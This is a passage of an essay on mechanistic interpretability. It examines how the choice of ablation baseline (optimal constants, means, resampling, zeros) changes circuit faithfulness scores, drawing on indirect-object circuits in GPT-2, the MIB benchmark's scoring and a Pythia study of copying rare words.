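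The optimal constant and the corrupted prompt gave similar losses for the median component, but the mean loss was more than eight times higher with the corrupted prompt. A minority of components must therefore account for most of the difference. Li and Janson would attribute the extra loss to spoofing, while a pluralist could say that these are the components where changing the names matters most.

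*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* shows the same kind of gap by comparing the mean ablation of each block in an image classifier with a disturbance of the same size whose channels are shuffled. In the smallest model, ablating a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled disturbance did almost the same damage. The damage therefore came mostly from disturbing the network at that point, regardless of what the block computed. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, the real ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled one, so the problem varies between networks.

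Li and Janson then searched for circuits with an algorithm that learns a probability for each edge of the network and fits the constants for the excluded edges at the same time. On indirect object identification, the best circuits with 1,000 edges had 32 per cent lower loss with optimal constants than with corrupted prompts, 62 per cent lower than with averages, and 88 per cent lower than with random prompts.

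Li and Janson also compared the circuit Wang and colleagues had found by hand with the best circuit the algorithm could find. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29 per cent lower. With the other baselines, circuits with fewer edges than the manual one had losses 84 to 85 per cent lower. They reason that the manual circuit should contain the important components, because people who understood the mechanism chose it, and so it should score well on a good measure.

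*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* gives a reason to doubt this. GPT-2 small gets about 0.9 per cent of these prompts wrong, naming the subject instead of the indirect object. When optimal constants replaced everything outside the manual circuit, the circuit reproduced almost all of the model's correct answers but only 10.0 per cent of its errors, compared with 15.2 per cent under mean ablation and 40.6 per cent under resampling. The resampling figure is partly a sign of a less stable circuit, which also lost about 9 per cent of the correct answers. But when the study restored 63 missing head outputs at particular positions, the circuit reproduced 75 per cent of the errors on new prompts, up from 14 per cent, while losing almost none of the correct answers. The manual circuit therefore leaves out components that the model uses, and a constant fitted to the average prompt can hide this because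 errors are so rare. On another task, completing Python documentation, the manual circuit reproduced more errors with optimal constants than with the other baselines, but some automatically found circuits reproduced fewer.

Fitted constants might also do some of the task themselves, or activate a mechanism that the intact model does not use. Li and Janson concede the second possibility but think it unlikely on complex tasks, because a network that kept many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. The backup name movers show that GPT-2 small keeps some spare mechanisms, at least for this simple task. Li and Janson's comparison of circuits found by their algorithm with random circuits of similar size is more convincing. With optimal constants, the random circuits had a loss of 2.72, against 0.18 for the ones the algorithm found. With averages, the losses were 4.53 and 0.26. The optimal constants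 helped the random circuits but did not make them perform the task.

Independent comparisons have been less favourable. The *MIB* test on GPT-2 small measured how far each circuit's behaviour departed from the model's, with 0 as a perfect score. Mueller and colleagues got about the same score with optimal constants (0.30) as with averages (0.29), compared with 0.03 for corrupted prompts and 0.75 for a random ranking. However, the test itself favoured corrupted prompts. To save computation, they also fitted the constants before the search rather than during it, so they did not test the full method. Even this simpler version was too slow for their larger models.

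In their last experiment on component importance, Li and Janson studied factual recall, again in GPT-2 XL. They replaced the subject's token vectors with a fitted constant instead of adding noise to them, then restored five neighbouring attention layers at a time at the last token. With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability, whereas no group of five recovered more than 20.2 per cent after noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7 per cent on average with the constant, against 7.0 per cent after noise. Recovery was therefore more concentrated in a few layers when the constant was used.

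Using the constant also weakened the claim that recall happens mainly at the subject's last token. After noise, restoring five MLP layers at that token recovered 19.3 per cent, more than half of the 33.8 per cent recovered by restoring them at all the subject's tokens. After the constant, the figures were 11.1 and 35.2 per cent, which suggests that the subject's earlier tokens matter more than the noise experiments had indicated. Without any restoration, noise lowered the probability of the right answer from 30.6 to 12.3 per cent and the constant lowered it to 8.7, as one would expect if noise leaves some information about the subject in place.

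### What the constant depends on

Li and Janson describe optimal ablation as canonical in a certain sense, but their proof shows only that the lowest loss is unique, not that the constant achieving it is. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a component's activation is 3 on one prompt and −3 on another, and that the output is its square. Replacing the activation with either 3 or −3 gives a loss of zero, so both constants are optimal.

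The lowest loss a constant can achieve depends on the dataset. Suppose a component writes 5 on prompt P and 1 on prompt Q, the model's output equals what the component writes, and the loss is the squared distance from the original output. If the prompts are equally common, the best constant is 3 and the loss is 4. If P is three times as common as Q, the best constant is 4 and the loss is 3. If the dataset contains only P, the best constant is 5 and the loss is 0. The loss is 0 for any component on any single prompt, because replacing its activation with the same value leaves the output unchanged. So optimal ablation cannot help to explain why a model gave a particular answer to a particular user.

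*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) shows how much the effect of an ablation can depend on the data in trained networks, though it uses a different ablation. Forcing the attention to be uniform lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.6 per cent on data like the training data, but had substantial effects on data of a different kind. The two effects were weakly correlated across models, at 0.24. A component that looks dispensable on one dataset may be essential on another, and fitting a better constant on the first dataset would not reveal this.

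The choice of loss matters too. If a component writes 0, 0 and 9 on three prompts, and the output is again whatever it writes, the best constant is 3 for squared distance but 0 for absolute distance. Li and Janson give a more realistic example, in which a model works out a good answer and then adds noise that changes its predictions without making them better or worse on average. The component that adds the noise matters if the loss compares the ablated model with the full model, but not if it compares the ablated model with the correct answers. Li and Janson compare with the full model, partly because this needs fewer samples.

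Optimal ablation also requires a decision about what counts as one constant. Li and Janson fitted a separate constant for each token position when they measured single components, but one constant for all positions when they evaluated circuits. This choice changes which circuit is found in the compiled transformer that computes proportions of "x". If each position has its own constant, the edge from the input to head 1.0 can still carry the usual positions, since they are the same on every prompt. Ablating the edge then changes nothing, so it is not in the circuit. If all positions share one constant, the head cannot tell the tokens apart by position, so it gives the same output at every token. The correct outputs differ, so the edge belongs to the circuit. Optimal ablation can therefore yield either of the two circuits that earlier researchers found with different baselines.

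A defender can argue for separate constants on the grounds that they can only lower the loss and the question asks for the best performance. But the same argument supports giving a component a separate constant for each of its outgoing edges, which would lower the loss further. Li and Janson reject this because it would add many fitted parameters and might increase what the model can compute. Their choice is sensible, but it is a judgement about what removal should mean, which the network itself does not determine.

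The constants also depend on what else the researcher ablates. Li and Janson note that the best values change with the circuit, which is why they could not use optimal constants in search methods that test candidate circuits one by one. In the factual recall experiment, they fitted the constant for the subject's tokens separately for each component they restored, to minimise the loss remaining after restoring it. Two layers' scores are therefore relative to different baselines, even though the same rule selected both.

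### Privileged for a question, or privileged outright

The best reply to these objections is that they identify the question optimal ablation answers but don't show that its answer is wrong. Li and Janson treat a low loss as support for the hypothesis that the component provides no relevant information for the task. In effect, they ask how much the model needs the component to *vary* with the input, so a component with a constant output should score zero.

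Trained networks do contain parts of this kind. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a circuit that matches opening and closing quotation marks. One of its attention heads uses a query, the vector that determines what the head looks for, that hardly depends on the text. Fixing the query to a constant raised the loss on general text by 0.000026 nats per token, while zeroing the head's output raised it by 0.000147. The head needs a query, but the query hardly needs to vary. Optimal ablation would correctly show that the variation matters little, but whether the query does anything is a different question.

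A baseline is *privileged for a question* if anyone who asks that question has to use it. It is *privileged outright* if it gives the component's real causal role, whatever the question. Li and Janson make a good case that optimal ablation is privileged in the first sense. Once the dataset, the loss, the treatment of positions and the set of ablated components are fixed, any other replacement that ignores the prompt overstates what the model loses when the component stops varying. Pruning is an even clearer case. An engineer who replaces a unit with a constant wants to know the least damage this can do, so the least harmful constant is the right baseline by definition.

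Li and Janson's argument does not establish the second kind of privilege, and they do not claim that it does. They concede that there may be no rigorous way to show that one measure of importance combines a component's effects in the "correct or canonical" way. A baseline would be privileged outright only if every claim about a component's role were an answer to the question about variation, and plainly not every claim is.

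Activation patching shows why, since it often relies on the effect that optimal ablation is designed to remove. Wang and colleagues learned that certain heads signal the position of the repeated name by giving later heads a false position and watching the answer change. Li and Janson would call this spoofing, but here it is the point of the experiment. Replacing the heads' output with a constant would not have shown whether they signal the name's position or its identity, because a constant deletes both. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, of three ablation methods, swapping in activations from an alternative input lowered accuracy most in a 32-billion-parameter model. It attributes this to the swapped activations being "not merely uninformative but actively misleading". That is an advantage for someone who wants to know what information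 a component passes to later layers.

Optimal ablation might still be privileged for the narrower question of whether a model *needs* a part, though Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, make nearly the opposite choice for a similarly worded question. They split the weights of a small language model into many simple parts and look for the few that are necessary on each input. They count a part as unnecessary only if the model's output is preserved when they remove it wholly or partly, in any combination with other unnecessary parts. They enforce this during training by searching for the removals that do the most damage. They therefore test whether *every* removal of a certain kind leaves the model unharmed, whereas Li and Janson ask only whether *some* replacement does.

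The two standards can disagree about the same part. In the earlier example, a component's activation is 3 or −3 and the output is its square. Replacing the activation with a constant 3 does no harm, so by Li and Janson's standard the model doesn't need the component. Halving the activation lowers the output from 9 to 2.25, so the component is necessary by a worst-case standard. Bushnaq and colleagues work with weights rather than activations, so this is only an analogy, but the disagreement does not depend on that difference. The standards suit different purposes, since the best case measures how little damage a deletion could do and the worst case shows whether a researcher can safely leave a part out of an explanation. A defender of optimal ablation can reply that "need" is ambiguous and that each of its meanings has its own right baseline. Optimal ablation can then still be privileged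 for one question, but only after someone has specified whether the best or the worst replacement counts, and that choice largely specifies the baseline.

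## One circuit with many faithfulness scores

Suppose one team reports that its circuit recovers 87 per cent of a model's behaviour, and another reports 60 per cent for a different circuit. If each figure holds only relative to a baseline, and the teams used different baselines, it seems nobody can tell which circuit is better. Researchers need to compare results in order to build on them, so this objection would count against contrast pluralism even if every argument for the view were sound.

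Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small had a faithfulness score of 87 per cent. Miller and colleagues later kept the circuit the same and changed how they measured its faithfulness, one choice at a time.

### Logit difference recovered

*Faithfulness* is how closely a circuit, with everything outside it ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour. On this task the behaviour is the gap between the logits of the right name and the wrong one. For the full model the gap averages 3.56. For the circuit it differs from that by 0.46, or 13 per cent, which leaves 87. Miller and colleagues call this score *logit difference recovered*:

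100 × E[*d(x)*] / E[*D(x)*]

*D(x)* is the full model's logit difference on prompt *x*, *d(x)* is the circuit's, and E is the average over prompts. A score of 100 per cent means the circuit separates the two names as far as the model does, and a higher score means it separates them further. A negative score means the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit.

A higher score is therefore not always better, since a circuit at 120 per cent is as far from the model as one at 80. The circuit with the closest score is not always the best description either. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller, "naïve" circuit without the backup and negative name movers, and its gap differed from the model's by only 0.1. They still preferred their full circuit, because the naïve one diverged more easily from the model when they knocked out the same heads in both.

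### Seven studies, seven procedures

Miller and colleagues list six choices that anyone who tests a circuit by ablation has to make:

- how finely to divide the network, for example into layers, heads or neurons;
- whether to replace a component's whole output, only what one later component receives from it (an edge), or a whole path from input to output;
- which value to put in;
- whether to treat all token positions alike or only those that the circuit specifies;
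- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

They then compared seven published studies, and no two had made the same choices.

| Subject of the study | What the researchers replaced | Replacement | Token positions | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads and neurons | Clean activations | All | Restore the circuit |
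| Factual recall | Layers | Clean activations | Specific | Restore the circuit |
| Indirect objects | Heads | Averages | Specific | Ablate the rest |
| Automated circuit search | Edges between heads and MLPs | Corrupted activations | All | Ablate the rest |
| Python docstrings | Heads | Clean activations | All | Restore the circuit |
| "Greater than" comparisons | Paths through heads and MLPs | Corrupted activations | All | Ablate the rest |
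| Athletes and their sports | Paths through heads and MLPs | Corrupted activations | Specific | Ablate the rest |

The table gives the procedures for evaluating a circuit, but two of the studies used a different procedure to find it. The indirect-object study searched with paths but evaluated with whole heads, and the docstring study searched at specific positions but evaluated at all of them.

The two tests in the last column are easy to confuse because both check whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. When a researcher restores the clean activations of the circuit's heads in a corrupted run, the clean signal can leave those heads along any connection, including ones outside the circuit. When the researcher instead replaces the activations on every edge outside the circuit with corrupted ones, the clean signal can travel only along the circuit's own edges. A circuit with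 a missing edge could therefore pass the first test and fail the second.

### How far the score moves

Wang and colleagues got their 87 per cent by replacing the outputs of whole heads outside the circuit, at the positions it specifies, with their averages over sentences that contain three unrelated names. Miller and colleagues tried alternatives to most of these choices.

| Change to the procedure | Effect on the score |
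|---|---|
| Replace edges instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100 per cent |
| Use activations from single prompts instead of averages | Lower |
| Treat all token positions alike | Lower |
| Average over more prompts to get the replacement | Higher, and rising steadily with the number |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |
| Test only prompts in which the indirect object comes second | Higher than for the other name order |

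In a post about their work, Miller and colleagues put the average score with edges at close to 150 per cent. They attribute the rise to connections that the original test left intact. The published circuit is a graph of particular connections, but the original test replaced whole heads outside it, which left all the connections between its own heads in place. The previous-token heads, for example, could still send information straight to the name movers, although the circuit has no such edge. Cutting these extra edges raised the score, so on balance they had been lowering the logit difference. Miller and colleagues call the high median concerning because edges at specific positions are the closest match to what Wang and colleagues proposed.

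The number of prompts averaged also affects the score more than one would expect. Miller and colleagues reproduced the 87 per cent by averaging only about four prompts. They suspect that an average over a few prompts still resembles the activations on those prompts and pushes the model towards particular wrong names, while an average over many just removes the information. They also found that the public code divides the requested number of prompts among all the templates, which looks like an oversight.

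The order of averaging can be worked out by hand. Suppose there are two prompts. On one, the model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 3. On the other, the model's is 1 and the circuit's is 2. The averages are 2.5 and 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100 per cent. But the separate percentages are 75 and 200, which average 137.5. The published formula is in effect a weighted average of the separate percentages, in which each prompt counts in proportion to the model's own logit difference:

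E[*d(x)*] / E[*D(x)*] = Σ *D(x)* · [*d(x)* / *D(x)*] / Σ *D(x)*

Prompts on which the model barely distinguishes the names get little weight here but full weight in the plain average. A prompt's percentage can be enormous when *D(x)* is close to zero, which probably explains why some prompts scored over 10,000 per cent.

Even the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues suggest that the average match comes partly from overshoots on some prompts offsetting failures on others, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched directly for the worst cases in three published circuits. They measured how far each circuit's output distribution diverged from the full model's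 under resample ablation, then examined the inputs with the largest divergence. The indirect-object and docstring circuits behaved differently from the model on ordinary inputs from their own tasks.

Researchers can't convert one score into another by adding a fixed amount, because the same change in method can affect circuits differently. Taking token positions into account raised the score of the indirect-object circuit but sharply lowered the score of the docstring circuit, which predicts the next argument name in the description of a Python function. The low docstring scores suggest that much of the model's computation for this task happens at positions the circuit leaves out. When the original study swapped whole heads without regard to position, the docstring circuit got 58 per cent of answers right, against 56 for the full model.

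### Differences of question and differences of estimate

The comparability objection treats all of these discrepancies as if they came from the choice of contrast, but they have several sources.

The number of prompts in an average affects only how well researchers estimate a quantity they have already chosen. A hundred prompts give a better estimate of the same average than four do. Small samples bias the score downward, but researchers can reduce this error by running more prompts, and pluralists and their opponents have no reason to disagree about it.

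The claim under test determines whether it is right to ablate heads or edges. Miller and colleagues recommend ablating edges if the circuit is defined as a set of edges, and ablating at particular positions if the definition specifies them. A researcher who replaces whole heads when testing such a circuit has evaluated a different one.

The order of averaging changes the quantity, but both figures come from the same runs, so anyone who has the results for each prompt can calculate either. Publishing those results would remove the problem and also show how much they vary across prompts.

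The choice of replacement value does change the question. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that identifies which of three sports an athlete plays. When they ablated the whole model with averages, it chose the right sport about 33 per cent of the time, the same as guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about another athlete, it was right 0 per cent of the time, because the other athlete always played a different sport. Averages leave the rest of the network favouring no sport, while activations from a corrupted prompt make it favour a wrong one. A circuit that would answer correctly in the first case may fail in the second, and the sports circuit also scored 0 with corrupted activations. Miller and colleagues add that this does not refute the original study, which set out to find where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate a complete circuit.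 Ablating the proposed location destroyed performance with either kind of replacement.

Under zero ablation, a circuit for the indirect-object task must include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Mean ablation over sentences that all end in a name already supplies this, so the circuit can leave it out. One reader of the post commented that a sufficiently clear question has a correct ablation, and the authors replied that this was what they had meant. Another observed that an average over ordinary web text should work as well as zeros, and the authors agreed that their wording had been imprecise. "Mean ablation" therefore doesn't specify a contrast until the dataset is specified, and two papers that both report using it may have tested different contrasts.

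This weakens the objection considerably. A privileged baseline would settle only the replacement value, and studies that used it could still differ in how they treat edges, positions and averaging. The jump from heads to edges appeared even though both cases used averages as the replacement. So the seven studies would remain hard to compare even if everyone rejected contrast pluralism.

### Small circuits and the price of a convention

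*Circuit Condensation* is a good example of a sound comparison that may carry over very little to another baseline. It trains the model so that a smaller circuit suffices, whereas most methods search for a circuit in a fixed model. Each round ranks the remaining edges by their estimated effect and removes the weakest. It then trains a small set of added weights until the reduced network reproduces the original model's predictions. The procedure keeps the cut only if task accuracy and general language ability stay within about 5 per cent of their starting levels. Otherwise it undoes the cut and tries a smaller one.

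The paper covers 32 combinations of four behaviours and eight models. In 30 of them, the condensed circuit was smaller than the one the strongest ordinary search found at comparable accuracy, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The comparison is fair because every method used the same prompts, the same division into edges and the same replacement activations, taken from matched corrupted prompts.

Under mean ablation, as an earlier example showed, docstring circuits of this kind scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B but 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B. These scores measure how accurately the circuit ranks the right argument name above three others, so guessing would score 0.25, and a circuit that scores 0.00 is being pushed towards wrong answers. With corrupted activations, the final docstring circuits in all three models scored 0.97 or more. A reader could not have predicted from those scores which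 circuits would fail under mean ablation.

Training may explain part of this fragility, since the added weights learned to work while the removed edges carried corrupted activations. But circuits from the ordinary search were similarly fragile when they cut a comparable share of the edges. The circuits that survived a change of baseline had generally kept most of the network. This makes sense because a small circuit leaves most of the model running on replacement values, so its score depends heavily on what those values are. Researchers value small circuits because they can check them exhaustively, but their scores also depend most on the contrast.

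### Fixing the counterfactual

One way to make scores comparable is to have everyone use the same contrast for each prompt. Mueller and colleagues did this in 2025 with MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which gives each prompt in its dataset a fixed corrupted version that they call the *counterfactual input*. They accept that this input largely defines the task. For example, if a random name replaces one of the names in the sentence, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name rather than simply producing the indirect object.

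The part of MIB that concerns circuits has four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. A method goes through these steps:

1. Using the training prompts, give every edge or component a score for its importance.
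2. Build circuits of several sizes from the highest-scoring edges, from 0.1 per cent of the network up to all of it.
3. On test prompts, replace every activation outside the circuit with the one from the prompt's assigned counterfactual.
4. Measure *m*, the logit difference between the right answer to the original prompt and the right answer to the counterfactual.
5. Compute faithfulness for each size and combine the results.

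Faithfulness here has a different formula from the one behind the 87 per cent:

*f* = (*m(C)* − *m(∅)*) / (*m(N)* − *m(∅)*)

*C* is the circuit, *N* is the full network, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. Subtracting *m(∅)* gives the score a natural zero, but the baseline then affects the score twice, once in running the circuit and once in setting the zero. The indirect-object circuit has a logit difference of 3.10, against the full model's 3.56. If that output stays at 3.10 and the fully ablated model has no preference between the names, *f* is 0.87. If the output stays the same but the counterfactual exchanges the names, so that the fully ablated model prefers the wrong one by 3.56, *f* is 6.66 / 7.12, or about 0.94.

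*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a formula of the same form, but it replaces everything outside a circuit with averages when running the circuit. A faithfulness of 0.9 in that paper therefore comes from a different experiment than a faithfulness of 0.9 on MIB.

To avoid depending on any one circuit size, Mueller and colleagues plot *f* against size and compute two areas. The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The *integrated circuit–model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line *f* = 1, and 0 is best. CPR measures how well a method finds whatever helps the model succeed, while CMD measures how closely its circuits match the model's behavior, including the model's faults. Leaving out the negative name movers, which lower the score of the right name, would therefore tend to raise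 CPR but could worsen CMD. A method whose circuits reach *f* = 0.5 over half the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half has a CPR of 1, the same as a method whose circuits match the model at every size, but its CMD is 0.5 instead of 0.

In the same year, a workshop on interpreting language models turned the benchmark into a competition, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). Three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. They uploaded either importance scores or finished circuits of nine sizes, and the organisers ran the ablations on test prompts the teams had not seen. The teams did not choose the baseline, so none could raise its score by picking a favourable one.

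This makes methods tested on the same model and task comparable, since they now differ only in the circuits they propose. Circuit sizes are comparable too, because MIB counts a component as all of its outgoing edges. Different models can also share a contrast, because the same prompt about Mary and John can be given to any language model. This is harder with other baselines, such as a constant fitted to one component of one network. But the names have to be single tokens in every model, and the arithmetic task excludes Gemma and Qwen because they split numbers into separate digits.

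### What a place on the leaderboard leaves out

MIB's results for GPT-2 small suggested that searches do better on the benchmark when they use the same baseline as its test, and the competition's results showed the same pattern. A fast gradient-based method had a better CMD with corrupted prompts than with averages in all eleven combinations of model and task that Arad and colleagues report, excluding the trained network whose circuit is known in advance. Finding out whether corrupted prompts keep this advantage would require a second leaderboard, scored with averages.

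A fixed pair of prompts also hides whatever the two prompts share, as in the Colosseum example. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* gives this as a reason for preferring mean ablation, which can also detect activations that are the same within each pair but vary between pairs. In the early experiments for that paper, activation patching gave good scores much more easily but produced circuits that the researchers found unsatisfying. On MIB, a circuit for indirect objects can score perfectly without the components that make the model predict a name, if the assigned counterfactual also calls for a name.

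Even with the contrast fixed, the ranking of the methods depends on whether they are scored by CPR or CMD. In the competition, an ensemble of several search methods had the strongest CPR, while a method that discards edges with inconsistent effects did especially well on CMD, and Arad and colleagues conclude that there was no clear winner. On indirect objects in GPT-2 small, the ensemble had a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03. These scores cannot describe the same set of circuits, because a CMD of 0.03 requires a curve that stays close to 1, not one that averages 2.43. The team presumably selected edges differently for each score, so "the ensemble's circuit" is ambiguous unless the measure is specified.

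More recent entries show the same split on a larger scale. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that its method, MAttr, ranked first on the official leaderboard in September 2026, with an average score of 5.6. This must be a CPR, because a CMD that high would be very poor. A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits separate the right answer from the wrong one several times as strongly as the model does. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared a new method with circuits released for MAttr, at the level of whole components, across twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the model. But when 1 − CMD was summed over the twelve combinations, the new method scored 9.1 out of a possible 12 and MAttr scored 1.0. The ranking reversed even though both methods were tested on the same counterfactuals.

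Mueller and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe a benchmark as a claim about what a field should consider important, and they include both areas because they regard both goals as valid. Such a convention can make results comparable, but it doesn't make its baseline the true one. The danger is that researchers will optimize their methods for the convention until a high score shows little more than a good fit to it.

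### When two scores can be compared

The simplest comparisons are between scores with matching contrasts, as in MIB. Two contrasts match only if they share the type of ablation, the dataset used to compute the baseline, the edges and positions, the output measure and the order of averaging. Contrast pluralism allows such comparisons, because if effects are real relative to their contrast, two effects relative to the same contrast are as comparable as any two measurements.

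Results from different contrasts can still bear on each other if someone states an assumption that connects them, such as linearity downstream of the ablated components. Where linearity holds, mean ablation and averaged resampling agree, so a study that relied on one method could use figures from a study that relied on the other, if both used the same dataset. This assumption can be tested. Miller and colleagues found that resampling gave the indirect-object circuit systematically lower scores than mean ablation did when they replaced whole heads, so linearity probably fails in that case. When they replaced edges, the difference was not statistically significant, so the assumption might be good enough there, although failing to detect a difference is only weak evidence for it.

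Researchers can also measure the link, rather than assume it, by testing one circuit under several contrasts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* takes both its average and single activations from the same kind of reference sentence, with three different names and the same template, so the choice of sentences cannot explain a difference between the two conditions. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests fixed sets of attention heads by removing them and by patching in two directions. It treats the results as a measure of sensitivity to the replacement and does not assume that one circuit exists independently of the procedure. Applying a finding to new prompts or models requires further assumptions.

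The objection is therefore right about bare percentages. We can't rank a score of 87% from one paper against 60% from another until we know how each was obtained, and the seven procedures show how often the methods will differ. But Miller and colleagues' measurements establish this without any philosophical argument. Rejecting pluralism would not make the two scores comparable, and pluralism at least helps us identify which information is missing.

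Contrast pluralism has a drawback that a better methods section won't remove. Sometimes changing the baseline will reverse the faithfulness ranking of two circuits, even though both baselines are admissible and both experiments are properly run. The pluralist then has to deny that either circuit is the better account of the behaviour as such, and can say only that one better explains why the model picks Mary over John and the other better explains how it comes to say a name. A defender of a privileged baseline can say that one of the rankings is wrong, but has to explain which one, and why the network rather than the benchmark makes it wrong.

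## An effect in Pythia that appears under one baseline only

Whether an effect appears at all can also depend on the baseline. Makou and colleagues looked for signs that language models use different circuits to copy rare and common words, then repeated their main test with three baselines. The effect was statistically significant under only one of them.

### Copying rare and common words

The researchers used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models' training text is public, so the researchers could count how often each word occurs in it. They sorted words into bands by frequency and used four of the bands, from low to very high, each with 703 words and the same mix of word lengths. A control condition mixed words from all four bands, with more of the most common words, as in ordinary text.

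Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The correct next word is the target, just as D is the correct continuation of "A B C D … A B C". All the words in a prompt come from one band, and the rule is the same in every band. The four larger models were right at least 92.9 per cent of the time in each band, so rare words were not much harder for them.

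To find circuits, Makou and colleagues ran ACDC with activations from corrupted prompts, in which other words from the same band replaced the repeated ones. They ran it three times for each model and condition, with new words and prompts each time, which gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits.

In the four larger models, circuits for rare words had more edges than circuits for common ones, and circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than circuits from different bands. This suggested that the circuits were specialised, but circuits with different edges may still do the same job, so the researchers tested what the differing edges contribute. They called the edges found in all five conditions the *universal core*, and the edges found in only one condition *band-specific*. They measured the core's accuracy, added one band's specific edges, and measured again, on that band and on the other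 conditions. If the added edges are specialised, they should improve accuracy most on their own band.

In the 410-million-parameter model, for example, the core alone got 51.4 per cent right. Adding a band's specific edges raised accuracy by 45.0 points on that band and by 43.4 points on other bands. The difference of 1.6 points is the *same-band advantage*.

### Three baselines

For the edges outside the circuit, the main experiment used activations from the corrupted prompts. The researchers then tried the average over those prompts at each position, and finally zeros. The table gives the same-band advantage in percentage points, calculated from the researchers' rounded gains.

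| Model | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 1.6 | 6.8 | −0.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 2.8 | 6.9 | just below 0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.3 | 4.8 | 0.1 |

The advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling (p ≤ 0.028) but in none under mean ablation (p = 0.094 to 0.211). Under zero ablation, it reversed in two models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B.

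Even under resampling the advantage was small, because the band-specific edges helped the other conditions 81 to 97 per cent as much as they helped their own band.

### An artefact, or an effect relative to one contrast?

Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from the resampled activations and the model has no separate computation for each band. Two further experiments support their broader view that the bands share a mechanism. In one, they copied the residual stream at the last token of one prompt into a run on another. In the four larger models, the output matched the first prompt's answer at least 94 per cent of the time, and it hardly mattered whether the two prompts came from the same band. This experiment used the whole model and only ordinary activations, so it does not depend on the choice of ablation method. It shows that the answer has the same format in every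 band by the last token, though earlier components could still have found it in different ways.

The other experiment checked whether the method could detect specialisation where it exists. It used small transformers trained on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer. A cue at the start of each prompt signalled which rule to use. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In those six, the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

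The zero-ablation result, which Makou and colleagues treat as critical, is weaker evidence than it looks. In the three largest models, zeroing everything outside the circuit brought accuracy below 0.4 per cent. An advantage cannot show up when nearly every answer is wrong, and a reversal of 0.1 points is only a few answers among thousands. They acknowledge that accuracy has little room to vary at this level. The best evidence for their reading comes from Pythia-160M, where the added edges still raised accuracy by 12.7 points under zero ablation but the advantage was zero.

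The mean-ablation result does not show that the effect vanished either. In the three largest models, the advantage was two to four times as large as under resampling, but it was not significant because it varied more between tests. When the researchers added a fifth band of even rarer words, the advantage was positive in all three repetitions for every model, and the p-value fell to 0.041 for two models. They call these p-values exploratory because the 18 observations for each come from only three repetitions and are not independent. But the significant results under resampling have the same weakness, because their observations also come from three repetitions.

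Under mean ablation, the universal core's accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent or less in the three largest models, compared with 28 to 32 per cent in the two smaller ones. The band-specific edges in the largest models were therefore added to a core that barely worked, and the gain from adding them may reflect how a broken circuit recovers. This makes the larger advantage difficult to interpret as specialisation, but it is also a reason not to treat the lack of significance as evidence against specialisation.

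Makou and colleagues repeated the study on subject–verb agreement. Pythia-410M had a significant advantage of 1.9 points under resampling and almost none under the other two baselines, but when they compared the baselines directly, no difference survived correction for multiple tests. They therefore decline to call the advantage an artefact, because a result can be significant under one intervention and not under another without a significant difference between the two. On the copying task, however, their case for an artefact rests largely on an effect being significant under one baseline and not under another.

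The advantage can be real relative to resampling, as a pluralist may say, and still be an artefact as evidence about the model. ACDC kept each edge because it mattered while the excluded edges carried corrupted activations from the same band. Some of the kept edges may only compensate for peculiarities of those activations. It would then be true that these edges help their own band most when corrupted activations from that band replace the rest, but false that the model copies rare words by a special route.

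A further experiment could separate these possibilities by testing a low-frequency circuit on low-frequency prompts while taking the replacement activations from high-frequency ones. The usual test changes the frequency band of the clean and corrupted prompts together. If the circuit's advantage comes from the replacements, it should shrink in the new experiment, but if it comes from how the model handles rare words, it should remain.

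Someone who believes in a privileged baseline has to say which of the three results is correct. Resampling seems the natural choice because the circuits in the larger models work well only under that baseline, though this is partly because the search used it. Under mean ablation, the circuits' accuracy on their own band fell to between 14 and 68 per cent, and we do not know how well circuits found with mean ablation would have done.

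The weaker conclusion that the band-specific edges have mostly general effects holds up better, even if the size of the band-specific remainder depends on the baseline. Under both resampling and mean ablation, these edges benefited other bands at least 66 per cent as much as their own.

### A result that survives a change of baseline

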